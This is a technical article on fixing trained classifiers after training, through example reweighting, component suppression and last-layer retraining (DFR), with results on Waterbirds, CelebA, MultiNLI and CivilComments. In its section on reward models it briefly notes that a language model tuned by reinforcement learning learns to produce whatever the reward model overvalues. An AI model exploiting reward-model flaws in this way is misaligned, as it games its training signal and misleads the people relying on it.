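# Correcting a Trained Model Without Full Retraining: Reweighting, Selecting Components and Refitting the Final Layer

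## What a trained model consists of and what can be changed afterwards

Correcting a trained model without full retraining means changing some of a neural network's stored weights, or some part fitted on top of them, after training has ended and before the network goes back into use. Such an offline fix makes sense only when the network has learned most of what its task requires and fails for a narrower reason, such as putting too much weight on the wrong features or having been saved at a bad point in training. It cannot supply relevant information that the network never learned. Most of the methods come from image and text classification, where failures are easy to count, and several also apply to the reward models that steer language models.

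### Encoder and head

Nearly all the networks at issue have the same two-part form. The encoder, which comprises every layer but the last, turns an input x (a photograph, a sentence) into a list of numbers h(x), the features. The final layer, or head, multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

z = w·h(x) + b

The result z is a score called a logit. With two classes, a single logit is enough, and its sign determines the predicted class. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts this logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 3 means about 95%. With more classes, the head has a separate set of weights for each class, and the model predicts the class with the highest logit.

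Training also needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, the loss. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. That comes to 0.05 if the probability was 95%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 3.0 if it was 5%. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the weights θ that make the average loss ℓ over the n training examples as small as possible:

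θ_ERM = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

An optimiser approaches this minimum in small steps, passing through the training data many times. Each full pass is an epoch, and a copy of the weights saved during training is a checkpoint. Every example counts equally in the average, which is a problem when some kinds of example are rare.

Fine-tuning continues training some or all of the layers from their existing weights on new data. Full retraining starts again with changed data or a changed objective, either from random weights or from a pretrained base. Much of this literature uses a pretrained base. The image classifiers usually begin as a ResNet-50, a standard image network, already trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and the text classifiers begin as BERT, an early language model trained on books and Wikipedia. "Standard training" therefore means fine-tuning the pretrained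 network, and full retraining means returning to that network and repeating the fine-tuning.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The usual test case is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs, labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds, and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background. The background is therefore a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the correct label. Researchers still use the dataset, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against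 Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, but the fault it imitates also occurs in medicine. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) cites melanoma detectors that treated a visible plaster as evidence against cancer, because plasters appeared only beside benign lesions in the training photographs.

A group consists of the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute. Waterbirds has four groups, of very unequal size:

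| Training images | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts in this order, which agrees with the original account by Sagawa and colleagues, where the 56 are waterbirds on land. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mistakenly describes the 3,498 as waterbirds on water and the 56 as landbirds on water, and a table in *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) makes the same swap. The error is easy to miss because the 95% shares are the same either way. It does not affect worst-group accuracy, the most important measure here, because that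 accuracy does not depend on how the groups are named.

Average accuracy hides failure on small groups. A classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right would still score 98.8% on data with the training proportions. Researchers therefore use worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any single group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds for 300 epochs, by which time it classified every training image correctly. On test images, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The model had fitted the rare training images but did not generalize reliably to new ones.

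In the validation and test sets, unlike the training set, each kind of bird is split equally between the two backgrounds. This provides enough rare cases to measure (642 waterbirds on land in the test set), and the average accuracy then weights the groups by their training proportions. An ordinary project would have a validation set as skewed as its training data, and Sagawa and colleagues expect that to make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier. Baselines also differ between papers. Kirichenko and colleagues measured 74.9% accuracy on the worst group after standard training alone, about fifteen points above the 2019 figure. A claimed improvement on Waterbirds therefore means little unless its baseline comes from the same experiment.

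Three other datasets recur. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and the model has to tell blond hair from other colours. Gender is the spurious attribute because very few of the blond people are men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are the spurious attribute because they are far more common in the contradictions. CivilComments contains online comments, which the model has to classify as toxic or not. The spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity such as a religion, race or gender.

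| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest training group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word | 82.8% | 65.9% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments that mention no identity | 92.1% | 55.6% |

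The accuracies come from Kirichenko and colleagues' models with standard training, and the group sizes come from Hill and colleagues. On CelebA, a task with two classes, the model's accuracy on its worst group is lower than random guessing would give. The CivilComments row needs caution because two versions of the benchmark are in use, and their worst-group figures are not comparable. Hill and colleagues merge all identities into one attribute, which gives four groups, while Kirichenko and colleagues score 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of a label with one of eight identities.

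### Reward models

Most reward models, which score a language model's answers, also consist of an encoder and a head. Developers typically take a language model and, as *WorldPM* (2025) describes, replace its last layer with a linear layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt in which someone has marked the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, puts the probability that people prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score equally and approaches zero as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other's. It depends only on the difference between scores, so the constant b cancels and the zero of the scale has no meaning. *OR Else* (2026) keeps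 the language model frozen and uses 8,000 preference pairs to train only a head of about a million weights (this head has a hidden layer, so it is not linear). Reinforcement learning then uses the trained reward model to adjust another language model, raising the expected reward of its answers minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. That language model therefore learns to produce whatever the reward model overvalues. Some systems lack this structure. The generative reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) write a critique before they give a score. Direct preference optimisation, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers, trains the language model on preferences without an explicit reward model, so there is no reward head to refit.

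### What a late fix can change

With the encoder held still, fitting a head comes down to one problem:

minimise over w and b: Σᵢ ωᵢ ℓ(w·hₜ(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the weight on example i, and hₜ is the encoder at checkpoint t. Standard training gives every example the same weight. Methods for correcting a trained model differ in which of these quantities they change.

**The weights on features, w and b.** Suppose that one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. With weights of 1 and 2, a gull at sea gets a logit of 3. A gull in a forest gets 1 − 2 = −1 and is classified as a landbird, even though the bird feature is correct. Changing the weights to 2 and 1 classifies both gulls correctly without changing the encoder. Real features are messier, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logits for a Waterbirds image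 are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. They also argue that standard encoders usually contain the desired feature. Last-layer retraining corrects the weights by freezing the encoder, discarding the head, and fitting a new head on held-out data that was not used to train the encoder.

**The weights on examples or their labels, ωᵢ and yᵢ.** A common rule weights each example in inverse proportion to its group's share of the data. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then counts about 86 times as much as it would in an unweighted average, and a landbird on land 1.4 times. Drawing rare examples more often can have a similar effect, as can discarding common ones until the groups are the same size, which would leave 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. Where the labels are doubtful, as human preferences often are, one can correct them or give them less weight.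 These changes affect a model only when it is refitted, which is a small fix if only the head is refitted but full retraining if the whole network is.

**The components in use, which are parts of h.** A component may be a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text), a whole layer or a direction in the space of activations, the numbers that a layer outputs. One can remove it or scale it. Bareeva and colleagues work with a method that represents an unwanted concept, such as the plaster beside a lesion, as a direction v of length 1. It replaces the activations a with

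a − v(v·(a − m))

where m is the mean activation over examples without the concept. The part of a that lies along v thus takes the value typical of clean examples, and everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

**The checkpoint in use, t.** Sagawa and colleagues also stopped standard training on Waterbirds after one epoch. Worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, compared with 60.0% after 300 epochs, while average accuracy differed much less (93.8% and 97.3%). Under group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, worst-group accuracy was higher after one epoch (86.0%) than after 300 (76.9%). Neither early nor late checkpoints are consistently better, so choosing between them requires measuring accuracy by group. One can also average the weights of several checkpoints instead of choosing one.

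### Offline fixes and corrections at each query

Bareeva and colleagues sort model corrections into full retraining, fine-tuning and post-hoc editing. Post-hoc editing includes changes made once before deployment, which then apply to every input, and changes made while the model is answering, which depend on the input.

Where the code performs the operation is a poor guide to which kind it is. The formula for suppressing a direction looks like something to compute afresh for each image. But if the activations a feed straight into a linear head, the corrected logit is

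w·(a − v(v·(a − m))) + b = (w − (w·v)v)·a + b + (w·v)(v·m)

and the right-hand side is simply another linear head, with new weights w − (w·v)v and a new constant. One can compute these once, store them and forget the projection. In this case, removing a component and changing the weights on features are the same act.

The "reactive" variant that Bareeva and colleagues propose first checks whether the input meets a condition, so it can't be reduced to a new head in this way. Their motivating case is a classifier that has learned to recognise horses partly by the hurdles they jump. Hurdles are striped, so the direction for hurdles overlaps with the direction for stripes, and suppressing it everywhere can make zebras harder to tell from horses. The reactive version runs the network, checks the predicted class or tests for the artifact, and reruns the later layers with the direction suppressed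 only if the condition holds. This avoids the suppression for zebras but requires a check on every query and a partial second pass on some. A head with the suppression built in adds no work per query but also applies the suppression to zebras.

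## Why useful features are often already present

Refitting a head requires an encoder that already holds the features the task needs, and a model's wrong answers do not show whether it does. A classifier that labels a gull in a forest as a landbird may have no feature that distinguishes gulls, or it may have one but give the forest more weight. Researchers call the feature that properly determines the label, here the bird, the core feature. To find out whether a network has it, they either remove the spurious cue, here the forest, from the input or fit a new linear classifier on the frozen encoder's features.

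### Removing the background

Kirichenko and colleagues made versions of the Waterbirds training set in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images, and another with the birds on plain grey. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each version and measured each model's worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same birds against grey.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, background removed |
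|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| No background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

In the 100% version, the training data contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The model misclassified most of its worst group on ordinary images, but its worst-group accuracy was 94% on images without backgrounds, 1.5 points below the model trained only on grey images. (Without backgrounds, the groups differ only in the type of bird, so the "worst group" is the type that the model classifies less accurately.) The pattern was the same when Kirichenko and colleagues trained models to name the background, with the bird as a perfectly correlated spurious cue. Worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on images without birds.

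The model in the bottom row was fine-tuned on images without backgrounds, so it could not have learned during fine-tuning that water goes with waterbirds. Its accuracy still fell by about twenty points on ordinary images. Some of the harm from backgrounds must therefore come from unfamiliar clutter around the bird rather than from the correlation between background and bird type.

Kirichenko and colleagues explain the recovery by logit additivity, their name for the finding that a Waterbirds image's logit is close to the sum of the logits for its bird and its background. They tested this by giving a trained model each test image in three forms: complete, bird only and background only. If a forest lowers a gull's logit from 1 to −1, removing the forest brings it back to about 1. On this account, the network processes bird and background almost independently and adds the results in its last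 layer, which is the part that a new head replaces. However, the evidence is a set of scatter plots for one dataset, made by pasting cut-out birds onto unrelated scenes. The logit is also only one weighted sum of the features, so its additivity doesn't show whether any single feature responds to the bird alone.

### Decoding from a frozen encoder

An image with a piece missing is an unusual input, which can distort the removal test. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a network trained on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The network still bases its answer on the top half after it is blanked out, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a blank area looks more like a 1.

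In decoding, one runs the trained encoder on unaltered labelled images, stores the features, fits a logistic regression that predicts the labels from them, and measures its accuracy on held-out images. The fitting data should contain equal numbers from every group, since otherwise the regression could score well by using the spurious cue. This is the same calculation as last-layer retraining, done for a different purpose.

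The images with two halves belong to the Dominoes datasets. The top half shows a 0 or a 1 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and is the spurious cue. The bottom half determines the label. Depending on the dataset, it shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from random weights so that pretraining could not supply the features.

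When the top half of the image always agreed with the label in training, the models had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. But a linear classifier fitted on the same encoders told 7s from 9s with 99% accuracy. It also did well on the clothes, but badly on cars and trucks. When the top half agreed with the label in only 99% or 95% of the training images, the linear classifier almost matched the best attainable accuracy on all three datasets.

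A control experiment in the same paper qualifies the result for clothes. Kirichenko and colleagues trained encoders on the top halves only, then fitted a classifier on their features to recognise the bottom halves. Its accuracy was 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. At 100% correlation, the encoders trained on complete images clearly beat these figures only on the digits. Features learned for distinguishing a 0 from a 1 were apparently enough to distinguish a coat from a dress, so high decoding accuracy on the clothes is not evidence that the network learned anything about clothing. Neither encoder helped much with the vehicles, where guessing would give 50%.

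In another experiment, the core feature became harder to recover as the correlation grew stronger. In ColorMNIST, the label depends on the digit and each class has a usual colour. With no correlation in training, a small network reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%. When 95% of the training images had their usual colour, accuracy fell to 40.8%, and a new head restored it to 91.6%. At 99.5% and 100%, the original accuracy was zero, and a new head raised it to 80.4% and 77.3% respectively. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the results with a new head as close to optimal. That description is fair at 95% but generous at 100%, where accuracy is still 17 points lower than with no correlation.

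### Standard and specialised training compared

If standard training already learns the core features, then methods designed to protect small groups should have little advantage once every model gets a new head. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this on six image and text datasets in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO, one of the specialised methods. After each model received a new head fitted on balanced data, standard training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90%. On every dataset, the specialised methods kept an advantage of at most one or two points. The best group DRO models gained nothing from a new head, except on satellite images, where the refit also adapted the model to pictures from later years. Group DRO thus seems to succeed mainly by finding a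 better head, although it trains the whole network.

A model's worst-group accuracy before refitting is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its encoder's features. In the same study, CelebA models trained without weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting, about five points below the best setting, and the highest afterward. Other training choices do affect the encoder's features. On satellite images, worst-group accuracy after refitting was 30% with a technique that blends pairs of training images and 42% without it.

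Many of the useful features come from pretraining. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds when only a new final layer was trained, and fine-tuning the encoder on Waterbirds first raised this to just 92.9%. For ConvNext Large, a stronger network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, the figures were 94% and 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of whether a network learns good features. On the other datasets, training the encoder on the task itself made a clearer difference.

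Kirichenko and colleagues also tested models without pretraining. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was only 53.9%, even after they retrained the final layer. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, it was 85.0%. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, too few for a model to learn the useful features from scratch.

Stronger networks seem more likely to have already learned the useful features. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, and found that the models with the highest average accuracy also had the highest worst-group accuracy after the final layer was refitted. ConvNext Large reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. The same relation held for satellite images but not for chest X-rays, where refitting often brought no improvement. These are image networks from 2022 or earlier. Hill and colleagues (2025) also state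 that refitting assumes an encoder with both core and spurious features, but their experiments use ResNet-50 and BERT, so they do not extend the finding to larger models.

### Evidence that networks suppress features

Research on simplicity bias points the other way. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, describe this bias as a tendency to learn only the simplest features that solve a task, even when more robust but more complex ones are available. They add that the field lacks a general definition of a feature, which is why the demonstrations rely on partly artificial data.

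In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. They then trained networks on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a network used, they shuffled one kind of feature at a time among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, whereas shuffling all the complex ones, as many as 249 in one experiment, left accuracy unchanged and the logits essentially the same. Large image networks trained on digits joined to vehicles likewise relied on the digits, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. Networks preferred the simple feature even when it was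 less reliable, reaching about 95% accuracy when the simple feature could give at most 95% and the complex ones could give 100%.

These experiments concern a network's output, and a feature that doesn't affect the output may still be present in the encoder. But Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem about the hidden layer. In a network with one hidden layer and a fixed head, training produces large hidden-layer weights on the simple feature but barely changes the weights on the complex feature from their small random starting values.

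In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used decoding and still found that training suppressed some features. They trained image networks from scratch on pictures that varied in shape, texture and colour. Before training, a linear classifier could already decode all three features from the upper layers with better than chance accuracy. Training a network on one feature made that feature easier to decode and the other two harder, though decoding accuracy for those two stayed above chance. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour remained almost perfectly decodable, while shape became harder to decode in some layers than it had been in the untrained network. Which feature prevailed depended on which was easier to decode before training.

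Hermann and Lampinen's most troublesome result for the premise comes from a small network trained on strings of 32 bits. Half of the bits carried an easy feature, which a linear function can extract. The other half carried a hard feature that requires an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, yet the network relied on the easy one even when it agreed only 80% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen could decode the hard feature reliably only from networks that were using it, and non-linear decoders did little better. They could still decode single bits fairly easily, with around 80% accuracy, so the other networks had kept much of the input to the exclusive-or without keeping its result.

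Kirichenko and colleagues say their findings do not contradict either paper, and this is convincing for the work of Shah and colleagues. Both groups saw worst-case failure at 100% correlation, and decoding then revealed features that the output did not reflect. At 100%, nothing in the training data shows which half of the picture is spurious. A few exceptions change that, because the simple cue does not predict their labels. Kirichenko and colleagues infer from the Dominoes results that the core feature is decodable if the correlation is below 100%, or if the core feature is not far more complex than the spurious one.

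The bit-string experiment does not fit that rule, since its easy feature was well short of perfect. It also differs from Dominoes in that it had only 256 training examples, its core feature was wrong a tenth of the time, and no linear function of the input could express that feature. Any of these differences might explain the loss. It is reasonable to expect a large pretrained network to contain the core feature if its training data include some exceptions to the spurious pattern, but not to expect the same of a small network trained from scratch on little data. Decoding requires only a logistic regression, so there is seldom a reason to assume the feature is present without checking.

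### What decoding leaves open

A good decoding score shows that the features contain the relevant information, but a refitted model may also rely on other information. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examines this using photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones did, so the researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group for refitting and testing.

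| Test images | Standard training | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a 21-point improvement for the group on which the model was least accurate before refitting. Worst-group accuracy usually means accuracy on whichever group is worst at the time, which after refitting is benign lesions without a patch. By that measure, the improvement is 13 points. In both classes, the refitted model is also more accurate on patched images than on unpatched ones, which suggests that patches still influence it. The new final layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

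Maps of where individual neurons respond suggest a further reason. Some neurons responded only to the patch and others only to the lesion, and a new head can separate those easily. But some responded to the lesion when it was alone and switched to the patch when one was present. Such a neuron's response can't be split into a lesion part and a patch part, so a head that keeps the neuron responds to both. Le and colleagues caution that activation maps may be inaccurate and that results from one dataset are not conclusive.

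The linear fit can also go wrong when the core feature is cleanly separate. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that the usual penalty on large weights favours directions in which the features vary a lot. If λₖ is the variance along direction k and vₖ is the weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance, the penalty is proportional to

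Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ

Relying on a direction with a variance of 25 therefore incurs a twenty-fifth of the penalty for relying equally on one with a variance of 1. If the spurious cue varies more than the core feature, the fit relies more on the cue.

They illustrate this with 1,000 artificial examples. The core feature separates the two classes almost perfectly. The spurious feature agrees with the label in only 90% of cases but is five times as large, and many other features are pure noise. Ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the spurious feature and used the noise features to fit the examples where it disagreed with the label. Whitening, which transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, largely fixed this. With the same settings and more noise features than examples, the formula that Holstege and colleagues derive for large samples gives the core feature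 a weight of about 0.97 and the spurious one about 0.004.

Their fitting data still contained the spurious correlation, whereas a balanced held-out set makes the cue much less useful for predicting the label. But such sets are small, so the refitted layer can easily fit patterns that occur only in the sample. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues fit 2,048 features on about 500 images. Balancing also removes only the correlation that someone knew about. If every held-out waterbird happened to be photographed in daylight, a high decoding score would not show how well the refitted model handles waterbirds at dusk.

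## Retraining the final layer on balanced data

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains a model's last layer on a held-out set with the same number of examples from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and researchers usually compare other ways of refitting the last layer with it.

### The procedure

1. Train the whole network in the standard way on the full, unbalanced training set. This step needs no group labels.
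2. Freeze the encoder, discard the head, run each held-out example through the encoder once and store its features. Rescale every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Build a balanced subset of the held-out data by keeping every example from the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to this subset, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (an L1 penalty).
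5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are ten fits, each on a new random subset, and average their weights.

With h̃(x) for the rescaled features and Bₖ for the k-th balanced subset, each fit solves

(wₖ, bₖ) = argmin over w and b: Σ_{i in Bₖ} ℓ(w·h̃(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

and the new head is the average

w̄ = (1/10) Σₖ wₖ,  b̄ = (1/10) Σₖ bₖ

The average of ten linear heads is also a linear head, and its logit is the mean of the ten logits. The corrected model therefore needs no more computation per query than the original.

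The L1 penalty tends to set many weights to exactly zero, whereas a penalty on squared weights (L2) only shrinks them. Kirichenko and colleagues chose L1 because the balanced subsets are small compared with the number of features (about 500 images and 2,048 features for Waterbirds). The only setting to tune is the penalty strength, λ. They fitted the final layer on half of the validation set with each of seven values of λ, kept the value that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refitted on the whole set. Where they had tens of thousands of images, they used an L2 penalty instead.

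Balancing by subsampling throws away a lot of data, which is the reason for the ten repeats. The MultiNLI validation set has 82,462 sentence pairs in six groups, the smallest of which has 613. A balanced subset therefore contains 3,678 pairs, less than 5% of the total. Each draw takes different examples from the larger groups but the same 613 from the smallest. The groups in CivilComments overlap, so Kirichenko and colleagues assigned each comment to the smallest group that contains it.

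### A worked example

In the earlier example of two features, c represents the bird (+1 for a waterbird) and s represents the background (+1 for water). The old head now has weights of 1 on c and 3 on s, and the refitted head has weights of 3 on c and 0.2 on s.

| Image | c | s | Old score, c + 3s | New score, 3c + 0.2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (majority) | +1 | +1 | 4 | 3.2 |
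| Waterbird on land (minority) | +1 | −1 | −2 | 2.8 |
| Waterbird on water, mostly hidden | −0.2 | +1 | 2.8 | −0.4 |

The new head corrects the prediction for the minority image. The majority image is still classified correctly, though the probability of "waterbird" falls from 98% to 96%. The third row shows how average accuracy can fall. The bird is so hard to see that its feature points slightly toward the wrong class. The old head classified this image correctly from the water alone, but the new head gives the water too little weight to do so.

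In balanced data, the background agrees with the label in only half the images, so a large weight on s lowers the loss on some images and raises it much more on others. For fully visible birds, the average loss on a balanced set is 1.07 with the old weights and 0.05 with the new ones. This example doesn't show why a network would learn the old weights. Even with a 95% correlation, the new weights would have the lower loss (0.04 against 0.12), because the bird feature here is never wrong. Real bird features are noisier, and a fit may also favour the background because it varies more.

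### Scores on the four benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with group DRO, which retrains the entire network and keeps shifting weight towards whichever groups have the highest loss. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, whereas DFR needs labels only for the validation set. These are the 2022 results:

| Dataset | Worst group: standard | Worst group: DFR | Worst group: group DRO | Mean: standard | Mean: DFR | Mean: group DRO |
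|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

DFR and group DRO tie on CelebA and CivilComments, where the gap between them is smaller than DFR's variation between runs (about one point). DFR has a small lead on Waterbirds and is three points behind on MultiNLI. It lowers mean accuracy by four to five points on three of the datasets and by under one point on MultiNLI, where it also gained least on the worst group. Group DRO lowers mean accuracy by similar amounts.

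DFR has an advantage in this comparison because it fits weights on validation data that group DRO uses only for tuning. A fairer comparison is with Spread Spurious Attribute, which uses the labelled validation set to predict group labels for the training set and then trains with them. It did better than DFR on CelebA (89.8%) and MultiNLI (76.6%) but worse on Waterbirds (89.0%) and CivilComments (69.9%). Neither method is clearly better overall, but DFR trains only a logistic regression once the original network exists.

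Later experiments broadly confirm the Waterbirds result. Le and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with five random seeds and raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6%. Landbirds on water then became the worst group, at 91.3%, and accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 99.6% to 95.6%. Le and colleagues reported that average accuracy rose from 91.2% to 93.5%, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues saw it fall. Le and colleagues took an unweighted average over the test images, half of which show a bird on the unusual background. If their results are weighted by the training proportions, as in the table above, average accuracy falls from 98.1% to 95.3%. Whether DFR lowers overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the rare combinations appear in the data the model is used on.

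Kirichenko and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison by Yang and colleagues, in which DFR performed best on average among a wide range of methods on benchmarks with unknown spurious attributes.

Hill and colleagues tested in 2025 whether the improvement comes from the balanced data or from training in two stages. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples between 0.05 and 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. The standard baseline models also received the held-out examples, so refitting had no advantage in the amount of data. Refitting gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the balance was worse. A refitted model's worst-group accuracy was also close to that of a standard model trained at the same ratio throughout. Most of the improvement therefore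 comes from the balanced data, and freezing the encoder reduces the computation needed to use it. The published gain on Waterbirds is also partly due to the benchmark, whose validation set is much better balanced than its training set.

Equal groups were not always the best choice. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy decline as the ratio approached 1, and they cite Qiao and colleagues (2025), who found that the best mixture for this dataset over-represents the majority groups. This may partly explain why DFR does comparatively poorly on MultiNLI.

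### What each step contributes

Kirichenko and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured worst-group accuracy again.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| No L1 penalty | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| Head fitted on training data | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Last two layers retrained | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers retrained | 90.7% | 83.0% |
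| All layers retrained from scratch | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Pretrained network fine-tuned on balanced validation data | 89.3% | 84.4% |

Retraining more layers did not improve accuracy. Retraining the last two layers matched retraining the last layer alone on Waterbirds (93.1% for both in that experiment) and did slightly worse on CelebA. Accuracy fell when more than two layers were retrained. The 35.6% for the whole network is not strong evidence against retraining the encoder, because that network had to learn visual features from scratch on about 500 images. The bottom row is the better comparison, because that network started with ImageNet weights. It came within four points of DFR on both datasets. With so little balanced data, the risk of overfitting from fitting more weights outweighs the benefit. The experiment does not show what would happen with a large balanced set.

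Averaging several fits also improves accuracy on the worst group. On CelebA, it rose from about 85% with a single fit to 88.6% with an average of three, and adding more fits made little difference.

When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the head on a balanced subset of the training data, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose only from 55.6% to 58.0%, compared with 70.1% when they used held-out data. The encoder had already adapted to the rare training examples, so their features no longer resembled those of new examples from the same groups. Plots of the Waterbirds features show this shift. To test this explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the encoder's training data and put them back only for fitting the head.

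| Head fitted on balanced training data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder saw the minority groups | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Encoder did not see them | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

On three of the four datasets, the model did better when its encoder had never seen the rare examples. On CivilComments, the network without them had a worst-group accuracy of only 8.4% before the refit. Someone with only a few rare examples may do better to save them for retraining the final layer than to use them to train the encoder. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend collecting a separate balanced validation set.

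DFR's performance depends only modestly on how the original network was trained. One Waterbirds network trained with stronger weight decay had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%, and refitting its final layer raised this to 88.0%. Across eight combinations of training settings, worst-group accuracy after refitting ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%.

Unlike whitening, the rescaling in step 2 leaves the features correlated, so some combinations of them still vary much more than others. When Holstege and colleagues re-ran DFR with whitening in 2026, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was higher than with either unscaled or rescaled features. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the differences were not statistically significant, apparently because DFR had already moved the head away from the high-variance directions there.

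### Earlier and related methods

Refitting the last layer is older than its use against spurious correlations. Moreau and Audiffren (2017), in *Post Training in Deep Learning*, proposed it as a finishing step for any network. (The term now usually refers to the later stages of training a language model, which is a different thing.) They froze every layer but the last and solved

minimise over W: (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(W·h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

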